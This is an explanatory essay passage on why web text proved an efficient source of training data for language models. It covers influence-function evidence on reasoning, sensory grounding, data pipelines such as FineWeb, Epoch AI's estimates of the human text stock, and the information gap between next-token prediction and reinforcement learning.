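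The accounts also differ about machines that do learn from text. Levine's account suggests that a language model should be much worse than a person at learning from new experience, because it copied people's conclusions without the method that produced them. Lupyan and colleagues' account gives no particular reason to expect this. The prediction is hard to test on current systems because developers add a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. If a 2026 system learns a new skill by trial and error, that is evidence about its whole training process, not only about what it learned from text.

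Copying a mind's functions is also different from repeating its sentences. Levine gave Patel the example of the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how individual words sound. A language model can write a whole recipe in it by combining two things it learned separately, even though such a recipe almost certainly appears nowhere in its training data. Levine thinks many of the models' unexpected abilities come from this sort of combination.

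### Which documents matter for reasoning

If models mostly looked up answers that people had written down, then Levine's copy would be very crude indeed. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking which training documents had made a given answer more likely. The direct way to find out is to delete a document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that millions of times. They used an estimate called an influence function:

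$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\nabla \mathcal{L}(x)$ is how the loss on document $x$ changes as each weight changes, and $\nabla f$ is the same for the log-probability of the model's answer. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished weights, which determines how far the weights would move if $x$ counted for a little more in training. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a large model it can only be approximated. A high score means that the document pushed the weights towards that answer. As a check, the team removed high-scoring documents from a smaller set used for later training and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

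They applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million documents sampled from the models' pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were easy mathematics problems involving two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations. The team chose kinds of problem that the model got right at least 80% of the time.

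The answer to a factual question often appeared in an influential document. It was in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For reasoning questions the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the sample did contain answers. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

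The documents that most influenced reasoning mostly showed how to do the problem. For the slope questions, pages that gave the formula or a short program for computing it appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which suggests that the models drew on a general method and filled in the numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern. Computer code was also much more common near the top of the rankings than in the training data as a whole, and pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common. Both were similarly over-represented at the bottom, among the documents that made the answers less likely, so code seems to have a strong influence in both directions.

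This is evidence against simple lookup, at least for easy mathematics. The models drew on what people had worked out and written up for each other, often as explanations on forums. But Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small sample of the data, and they note that the models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely, because the documents they did find were so relevant and because it would be odd for a model to need rare documents for small sums. They also ignored the effects of later training and held fixed the part of the network that determines which earlier words to draw on. Their results are weak evidence about harder reasoning, where a model may have far fewer worked examples to learn from.

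### What text says about the senses

People born blind can show how much a person can learn about the visible world from words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people born with limited vision represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models could also recover part of the structure of colour perception from text alone, and Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could predict people's sensory judgements in six modalities. A review by Wang, Bedny and colleagues compares blind people's visual knowledge with that of language models to work out which aspects of the visible world a learner could in principle get from language.

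Xu and colleagues point out that blind people also have touch and internal bodily sensations, which carry some of the same information as sight. Someone who has never seen a cup can feel that it's round and hollow. A model trained only on text has no senses, so it gives a cleaner test of what language alone contains.

Xu and colleagues ran that test with four models and about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had trained on images as well. Each model rated the words on 18 scales. Six were about the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how far they experience it through actions of the torso. The other seven didn't ask directly about either, and included how exciting or calming a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. The researchers gave the models the same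 instructions as people in two earlier surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. They then compared each model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with each other.

The table shows on how many scales the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves.

| Model | Trained on | Not about senses or movement (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
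|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The two text-only models matched people in 6 of 14 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, but in none of the 22 on sensory and movement scales. Xu and colleagues found that training on images was associated with closer agreement with people on vision-related scales. But Gemini, which was also trained on images, matched people on none of the sensory scales, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than image training, so it's hard to say how much the images contributed.

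The researchers also looked at the scales in combination. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people consider pasta much more like noodles than like roses. On this measure, OpenAI's two models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the first group of scales (by 0.13 standard deviations), but much worse on movement (by 1.87). Google's two models were more than 2 standard deviations worse on both. Sensory knowledge therefore seems to vary a lot between models, while movement was a weak point for all four.

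These tests measure whether a model describes concepts as people do, so a model could rate "flower" oddly for smell and still give good advice about growing roses. The results also depend a good deal on the form of the question. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on two tasks from cognitive science that call for free descriptions of abstract concepts. People's descriptions of such concepts are full of bodily sensations, emotions and social situations, and the study found a large and consistent gap between these and the models' descriptions. Earlier studies cited in the paper asked for ratings instead, and found that language models can approximate people's ratings of emotional and sensory qualities. The paper also reports features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensations, internal states and social life. The models may therefore have learned much of this information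 from text without using it the way people do when they describe a concept freely.

### Skills nobody writes down

The weak results on movement make sense, given what people write. Few people have explained how to hold a cup, since anyone who can read the explanation can already do it. Instructions for harder skills leave out most of what matters. A manual may tell a beginner to bend the knees when serving at tennis, but even a very good player could hardly put the exact timing into words.

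Levine relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks people find hard tend to be easy for AI, and vice versa. Calculus and chess are difficult for people but turned out to be comparatively easy for machines, while picking up an object seems effortless to people and is still a hard problem in robotics. Levine gives the example of an Olympic swimmer who has practised so much that she no longer has to think about her strokes. Once a skill becomes this automatic, people can't put it into writing, because they can only write down what they notice. Spiegel's examples of what text can't teach, such as sweeping a floor, are skills of this sort.

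Text carries a lot of knowledge about physical events, but not much of the skill of taking part in them. Levine gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. A model trained on text and images can make a reasonable guess about what will happen to someone who walks across the floor, which he says no self-driving car in 2009 could have done. But knowing that people slip on wet floors helps only a little with keeping one's balance on one. To learn that, a machine would need another source, such as practice or recordings of people moving.

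A lot of other knowledge is missing from text because people had no particular reason to write it down. A nurse may know which doctor on the ward to call about which problem, and an engineer may know which alarm to ignore. When they do write such things, it is often in private messages that never reach the public web. Unlike the feel of a tennis serve, this knowledge is fairly easy to put into words, so in principle developers could get it by paying people to write it or by gaining access to company records.

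Writers select what matters before a network sees the text. Levine thinks that having a task may help robots do some of the same selecting with raw video. Someone who watched sport for a year and only then learned that she had to play tennis would have wasted most of the year, because she wouldn't have known what to look for. This is still a hope, and Levine says that it wouldn't solve everything.

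### Whether people need language to think

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson dispute the claim that language makes people intelligent. They argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. Their case rests partly on brain scans, which show that a network of brain areas becomes active when people hear or read sentences but stays quiet when they work with numbers, interpret actions or think about what someone else believes. If people used language to think, one would expect this network to be active during those tasks too.

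Lupyan and colleagues reply that such a separation in adults doesn't show that language played no part in building the other abilities. They suggest that processing sounds and grammar, like other skills, becomes specialised with practice and so ends up in its own part of the brain. They see similar specialisation in language models, where researchers have found circuits for matching verbs to nouns. The existence of these circuits doesn't mean that a language model's ability to diagnose patients has nothing to do with language.

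Lupyan and colleagues also cite evidence from people who have less language. Deaf people who grew up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with tasks about other people's beliefs. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some reasoning puzzles that involve no words, and they find it harder to see that a cherry and a brick are alike in colour. They do not show marked problems in understanding other people's beliefs, which Lupyan and colleagues take to mean that language helps this ability develop but is not needed afterwards. In experiments on people with normal language, named categories are easier to learn than unnamed ones, and tasks that occupy verbal abilities make it harder to learn rules.

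This evidence varies in strength. A deaf child without a sign language also misses much conversation, schooling and company, any of which could affect the results. A stroke that damages the brain's language areas often damages neighbouring areas too. The experiments on healthy adults avoid these problems, but they show only that words help with particular tasks, not that language makes human intelligence possible.

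This dispute matters less than it might seem to why text worked as training data. Even if Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson are right that people think without language and use words only to pass on the results, text would still be a vast collection of thoughts that people wanted to share, and very valuable to a learner that can't have those thoughts by itself. Their position here is quite close to Levine's. It counts against what Lupyan and colleagues claim about human minds, but not against most of what they claim about artificial ones.

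### A network that never meets language

Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct way to settle whether language is special would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on nonlinguistic data, using wordless versions of the tasks. They expect the nonlinguistic networks to do well on the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, in most cases better than the networks trained on language, but to struggle with understanding other minds, with analogies and relations, and with learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

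Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on images together with language matched activity in the human visual cortex much better than networks trained without the language. This shows that words can change what a network learns from pictures, though a closer match to brain activity doesn't necessarily mean that a network can do more tasks.

The full test would be difficult to run fairly. Video from the internet is full of speech, captions and street signs, so researchers would have to remove the language before training on it. Even silent video mostly shows a world that people have arranged, with sorted shelves, marked roads and games played by rules. The researchers would also have to give both networks comparable amounts of data and computation, and it isn't clear what amount of video is comparable to a billion words.

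The results could also be hard to interpret. If a network trained without language became good at analogies and at understanding other people, Lupyan and colleagues would be wrong. But if it failed, Levine could say that it learned in the wrong way and that a system that learned as humans do would have succeeded. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need a nonlinguistic system known to learn from experience at least as well as an animal does. If such a system could find its way around a forest and use simple tools but never learned to count past four, that would be good evidence that the abilities it lacked have to come from other people.

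## How much human text there is, where it came from and how much is left

People posted recipes, match reports, software manuals and complaints about landlords on the web for other people to read, not to train neural networks, and from the 1990s it cost almost nothing to publish a page. Nobody could have afforded to commission the same amount of writing. In *Will we run out of data?* (Epoch AI, 2022, rewritten 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That word count is of the same order of magnitude as the text in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web.

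Search engines had made all this writing easy to collect. Search companies use crawlers, programs that download a page, record its links and follow them to more pages. Writers who wanted readers had good reason to leave their pages open to crawlers. Common Crawl, a non-profit project, has crawled the web since 2007 and gives away the copies. By mid-2024 it had published 100 snapshots, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers.

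Readers had even sorted some of the text. For GPT-2, OpenAI used pages that people had linked to in Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score for how much users like a post. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on those pages, Wikipedia and books to pick similar pages out of Common Crawl.

### From a crawled page to training data

FineWeb is an open collection of English web text drawn from Common Crawl. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built it and documented every step that a downloaded page, such as a blog post about mending a bicycle tyre, would go through to get in.

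The crawler saves the whole page, including code that typically makes it 10 to 20 times the size of its plain text. A program called trafilatura extracts the post and drops most of the menus and other clutter. Common Crawl also supplies a ready-made text version, but it keeps too many menus. A small model trained on that version did clearly worse than an identical one trained on trafilatura's output. Penedo and colleagues tested the later steps the same way, training models of 1.71 billion weights, usually on 28 billion tokens each, and scoring them on eight benchmarks.

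The first filters remove pages on blocklisted adult sites, pages that a language classifier doesn't recognise as English, and pages with too much repeated text. The tyre post passes all three. After these filters, about 36 trillion tokens remained from the 96 snapshots that the team used.

Other sites may have copied the post under a new headline, so the next step looks for near-duplicates with a technique called MinHash. It lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. A hash function turns each run into an arbitrary-looking number, and the program keeps the lowest. Two documents get the same lowest number with a probability equal to their similarity $s$, the fraction of all their five-word runs that appear in both. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if every number in any one group matches.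 The probability of that is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The program almost certainly catches two pages that are 90% similar. It catches about 77% of pairs that are 75% similar and only about 5% of pairs that are 50% similar. It then keeps one page, chosen at random, from each cluster of duplicates.

The last filters remove text that doesn't read like prose. For example, they drop a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A few older rules remove pages containing things like "lorem ipsum", the dummy text designers use to fill a layout.

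| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) | Kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and first filters | 36 | |
| Removing duplicates within each snapshot | 20 | 56% |
| Last filters | 15 | 75% |

Other teams have published counts that start from the raw pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filters that cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.7 billion, or 15%. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the language check left 48% of documents, and filtering and deduplication then each halved the data. The strictest case is *WanJuan-CC* (2024), whose developers kept 1.48% of the original data, mainly because deduplication removed 90.2% of what reached it. One team may therefore discard pages that another would keep.

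### How much of it is distinct

FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include several copies of many pages, because Common Crawl often revisits the same address and Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within each snapshot. They had first tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on this smaller set was hardly better than one trained with all the duplicates left in.

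To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013. Removing everything that also appeared in later snapshots had left 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the discarded text, after removing the duplicates within it. The discarded text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. It seems that good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so a page that appears only once is more likely to be junk. Leaving in several copies of a page may even help, because it gives more weight in training to text that stayed online.

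*daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses a collection with a similar amount of English text, about 4.28 trillion tokens. NVIDIA built it from 99 Common Crawl snapshots by removing duplicates across all of them. So more than ten years of Common Crawl contain roughly 4 trillion tokens of distinct English text, some of it low in quality.

Quality can make up for quantity to some extent. Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a classifier that needed less compute to imitate the ratings, and ran it over the whole of FineWeb. Pages rated 3 or higher contained 1.3 trillion tokens. Small models trained on 350 billion tokens of this educational text scored 37% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 33% for those trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text. But the selected text matched general web pages and forums less closely, and the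 classifier favoured history and teaching over entertainment and travel. Developers who filter heavily for exam results may lose some of the breadth that made web text useful.

### The internet or the transformer

Kevin Lu, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet*, that people credit the transformer for progress that mostly came from data. He said the internet suited next-token prediction so well because it is abundant and diverse, has a natural order of difficulty, and is about things that people care about.

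The evidence for abundance and diversity is strong. Relevance is also plausible, since people choose what to post and what to link to, and OpenAI relied on those choices to select GPT-2's training data. The web has text at many levels of difficulty, from spelling exercises to research papers, but developers usually shuffle documents, so a model doesn't start with the easy ones. It still tends to learn common patterns before rare ones. Some developers now impose an order on the data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety, followed by 5 trillion chosen for quality.

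The strongest reply to Lu is that broad competence should have appeared much sooner if the internet were the only thing that mattered. Common Crawl was already giving away web text a decade before GPT-3, but nobody built anything like GPT-3 with it. Training one of the older networks on hundreds of billions of tokens would have been far too slow.

Lu's supporters can answer that some other network would have worked, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is some evidence for this. NVIDIA replaced many of the transformer's attention layers, in which each position looks back at all the earlier ones, with Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and reports about the same accuracy as other leading open models. But the model still has attention layers, and NVIDIA built it years after the transformer with far better chips, so it can't show that a different design would have worked in 2018.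 Lu is therefore more convincing about which ingredient would be harder to replace than about why broad competence arrived when it did.

### Why the models needed so much

Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day over twenty years would hear about a billion words, or 1.3 billion tokens, which is more than anyone actually hears. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, more than 200 times this upper limit. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 25,000 times the limit.

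Because each example adjusts a network's weights only slightly, a model needs a lot of text to learn rare things. The tireless listener would meet a kind of problem that occurs once in every ten million tokens about 130 times in twenty years. GPT-3 would meet it about 30,000 times during training, and DeepSeek's model about 3.3 million times. A child may learn a sum from far fewer examples, but a model that needs thousands can learn it only if the text contains thousands.

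The comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because a child also sees and touches things and can ask questions. A model also learns some law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, a combination no twenty-year-old has. So some of the extra text goes toward breadth, and only the rest reflects slower learning. Either way, a training method that needs this much text could only work with a source as large as the web.

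### Epoch AI's estimate

In its summary of the 2024 paper, Epoch AI puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock leaves out poor text and counts good text more than once, because training a model on it several times is useful.

Villalobos and colleagues started with the number of web pages. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and estimated its size at 250 billion pages. Common Crawl data put the average page at about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes:

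$$250\times10^{9}\ \text{pages} \times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes} \div 4\ \text{bytes per token} \approx 440\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

Each of these numbers is uncertain, so the researchers ran simulations that drew each one from a range. The median result was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mostly because the page count could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

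They then adjusted for quality. In one study they cite, the best results came from keeping about 10% of the raw text, while in another, careful filtering removed only about 30%. They estimated that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss in performance. Finally, they allowed for repetition, since experiments suggested that training on the same text several times could be equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much unique text. They lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would waste too much computation. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples the effective amount, 510 trillion becomes 306 trillion.

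As a check, they also estimated how much text people upload. Internet users added between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the total over the years is about 3,100 trillion. This includes private messages and closed social networks, so it is only an upper limit.

In an earlier version from 2022, Epoch expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, around half of them from books and scientific papers. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. Accounting for the gains from training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five.

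To estimate when the stock would run out, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. The first extended the historical growth in dataset sizes, about 2.4-fold a year. The second started from computing budgets. With 20 tokens per weight, the training cost of $6ND$ FLOPs means that a budget of $C$ FLOPs calls for $D$ tokens, where

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOPs would need about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. Epoch expected developers to reach this point in 2028, with an 80% chance of it happening between 2026 and 2032. Companies that train on more text per weight than usual would use up the stock sooner, in 2027 at 5 times the usual ratio and in 2025 at 100 times.

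The usable share is probably the weakest part of this calculation. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens in all languages. If between a third and a half of that is English, the 4.28 trillion distinct tokens in NVIDIA's collection are about 7% to 10% of the English text. This comparison is rough because the two counts may define a distinct page differently. Still, it puts the usable share at or just below the bottom of Epoch's range. With that share, the effective stock would be above 100 trillion tokens, near the low end of the 90% interval.

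### Where the stock stands in late 2026

Some developers publish the size of their datasets. DeepSeek reports 32 trillion tokens for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model and 33 trillion for the larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion.

| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 | 0.1% |
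| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 | 5% |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 | 4% |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 | 6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 | 11% |

Even the largest of these runs used only about a tenth of Epoch's central estimate, or perhaps a third of the lowest plausible one. It also fell short of Epoch's trend of 2.4-fold annual growth, which would have taken the largest datasets from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to almost 60 trillion by 2026. The totals in the table also include synthetic text. Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Token counts also depend on how software splits up words, and Motif 3's 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion with the tokenizers other open models use.

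Few public figures cover the largest companies' training data. Epoch found no published dataset size for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, and inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of their training compute. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases of models whose weights anyone can download. Of these, 37 met the audit's standard for disclosing the size of their data, but only three met it for the mix of subjects and two for the mix of languages. Some developers have disclosed less over time. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over successive releases, and Meta named the sources and proportions behind its first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for later ones.

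So I see no public sign that anybody has used up the stock, although 2026 is the first year of Epoch's interval. A closed developer could be much closer to the limit. Good text is already scarce enough that developers rephrase it to get more. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only its best web pages, but for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) it also rephrased the next tier down, which gave 2.1 trillion new tokens. Using up the stock wouldn't stop progress at once. Epoch calculates that developers could keep training larger models on the same text and gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the improvement levelled off.

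### AI-written pages

The web is still growing, but people are writing a smaller share of the new text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, ran almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl through a detector of AI-written text. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

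The figure was 35% among pages with a detectable date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is a less reliable guide to the whole web. According to InfoCom's *Pew* (2026), a Greek news report on the study, such pages make up only 10% to 15% of each sample, and Pew warns that they aren't a random selection. Pew also checked 62,370 pages with a commercial detector, which agreed with the first one 96% of the time. But Pangram makes both detectors, so they could share the same mistakes.

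Other estimates are higher. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* cites the marketing firm Graphite's estimate that AI was the main author of 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026. It also cites a preprint from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, which estimated that 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Both estimates cover only new material, while Pew's 10% includes pages that have been online for years. The share also varies by type of site, from 9.35% on .com addresses to 0.76% on .gov.

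AI writing on the web mostly affects developers' supply of recent text, since the human text from before late 2022 is still in the archives. A model needs recent pages to learn about recent events, and AI writing is most common on those pages. Motif 3's developers, for instance, collected data up to March 2026. Developers can run a detector over such pages, but a detector can't easily tell a human article lightly edited with AI from one that a model wrote from scratch, and Pew's threshold counts both.

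### Closed sites and missing languages

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that in about a year such restrictions had spread to roughly 5% of all the tokens in C4, an older and widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of those from its most important, actively maintained sources. The restrictions don't remove anything from existing archives, but they are often on sites that keep publishing new material, so they reduce the supply of future text much more than the existing stock.

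The stock is also very uneven across languages. For *OBELICS* (2023), a dataset of images and text, researchers ran 41.2 billion Common Crawl documents through a language classifier and discarded 63.6% as not English. More than a third were kept as English, although fewer than one in five people speak it. Processing can raise the share of English further, as when NVIDIA translated pages from nine other languages into English for Nemotron 3 Nano.

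A language that makes up a ten-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token collection has 1.5 billion tokens, half as many as the copy of English Wikipedia in GPT-3's training data. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 75 million weights, smaller than GPT-1. A large model can still be useful in such a language because it applies what it learned from English and other big languages. It has far less training text on subjects that people have written about only in the smaller language, such as local law, local history and jokes.

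## What each piece of learning signal costs

Anyone can download FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens for free, but training on them takes a great deal of computation. How much a model learns per unit of computation depends on how often its weights are corrected and how much each correction can teach it. Next-token prediction does well on both counts, while reinforcement learning does badly on both, especially when it starts from an untrained network. Yet since 2024 developers have made large gains by applying reinforcement learning to language models, and any explanation of why text was an efficient source of learning signal has to account for those gains too.

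### A graded answer for every token

Suppose a network with 100 billion weights trains on a document of 10,000 tokens. The forward pass, which calculates the network's predictions, uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is about 6 FLOPs per weight per token, which is the 6 in the $6ND$ formula for training compute, and about $6\times10^{15}$ FLOPs for the whole document.

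For this, the network gets 10,000 corrections, one per token. Each one includes the right token, not just the fact that the network was wrong.

During training on a 10,000-token document, a transformer can work on all the positions at once because the text already exists. It predicts the 5,000th token from the 4,999 that the writer wrote, even if it would have predicted different ones. Computing the learning signal also doesn't require running an outside program, playing a game or having a person grade the answers.

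In a rollout the model writes the 10,000 tokens itself, and it can't start on token 5,000 until it has picked token 4,999. This adds only one forward pass of arithmetic, for a total of about $8\times10^{15}$ FLOPs. But it is slow, because a chip that generates one token at a time spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Developers recover some of that time by generating many rollouts at once.

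A program then has to score the result. For a maths problem it can compare the final answer with an answer key, but for software it has to run the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model, reports that scoring took long enough that the team ran it while still generating other rollouts. Scoring software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and the model improved little on those tasks over its predecessor.

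### Bits per FLOP

A simple identity separates the two things that matter:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A sample is the unit that receives one piece of feedback. In pretraining it is a token, and in reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end it is a whole rollout. In the example, prediction uses $6\times10^{15}$ FLOPs for 10,000 samples, while reinforcement learning uses $8\times10^{15}$ for one. On the first factor alone, prediction produces about 13,000 times as many samples per FLOP.

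The second factor depends on how surprising the feedback is. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward only records success or failure, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets 6.6 bits from a success, but only one rollout in a hundred succeeds. Each of the other 99 carries about 0.014 bits, since the model was almost certain to fail anyway. The average is 0.08 bits.

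| Chance of success | Bits per rollout, at most | Rollouts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 5,500 |

A model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits from each rollout, so it takes many rollouts to turn a fairly reliable system into a very reliable one.

A language model well into training still has a loss of about 1 to 3 bits per token, depending on the text. At 1 bit per token, a 10,000-token document provides 10,000 bits. A rollout of the same length provides at most 1 bit, or at most 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In that case, prediction provides about 165,000 times as much information per FLOP, counting the extra forward pass needed to generate the rollout.

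Even with equal numbers of samples, learning the right answer is at least as informative as learning whether a guess is right. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Learning which one is correct provides 1.49 bits on average. Sampling an answer from those probabilities and learning only whether it is right provides 0.91 bits. The two are equal only when there are two possible answers, because then a wrong guess reveals the right one.

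The gap is widest at the start of training. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of hitting one particular next token. It would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Every rollout would fail, and a reward that never changes carries no information. Karpathy described this problem with agents that press keys at random. Prediction has its largest loss at this stage, so an untrained network learns the most from it.

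*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* shows the effect in a toy experiment. A small network had to memorise one number from a range. When training showed it the number, it needed two tries whatever the size of the range. When it learned only whether its guess was right, it needed 19 tries for a range of 10, 129 for a range of 100 and 599 for a range of 500. Memorising a number is very different from learning a language, and the author's attempt to repeat the test with language models failed because the models learned the task in only 3 of 120 runs.

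### Two estimates for large models

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to leading systems. He estimated that reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

For prediction, he starts from the roughly 16 bits needed to specify one token in the vocabulary. Knowing how common each token is brings this down to about 11 bits, and a model well into pretraining has about 3 bits left to learn from each token. That fits Chinchilla's compression of Wikipedia to two thirds of a bit per byte, or about 2.7 bits for a four-byte token.

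For reinforcement learning, Ord notes that DeepSeek's model used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Training on rollouts that long yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Tasks that take a person an hour or more need far longer rollouts. On one set of such tasks, the research organisation METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, including what it read. Ord guesses that 1 million tokens of written output would have been reasonable, and training on rollouts of that length would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens.

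Ord also checked whether a model could absorb 3 bits from every token. He assumed GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ weights and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. The weights take up about $3\times10^{13}$ bits of storage, or 3 bits per token, which is just enough. But a weight can probably hold far fewer bits of information than it takes up in storage. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman of Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.2 bits per token, which is a fifteenth of Ord's number but still 2,000 times the 0.0001 bits per token he gives for 10,000-token rollouts.

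Schulman explains why a rollout carries so little. Language models usually learn from rewards by a policy gradient method, which calculates the change in the weights that would make a rollout more likely and multiplies it by a single number, the advantage. In DeepSeek's version, the model answers each question $G$ times, and the advantage of answer $i$ compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

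$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The change in the weights has billions of components, but only $A_i$ contains information about which answers were right. The method calculates everything else from the model and the text the model wrote. If all the answers in a group succeed or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With 16 answers per question and a 1% success rate, that happens about 85% of the time.

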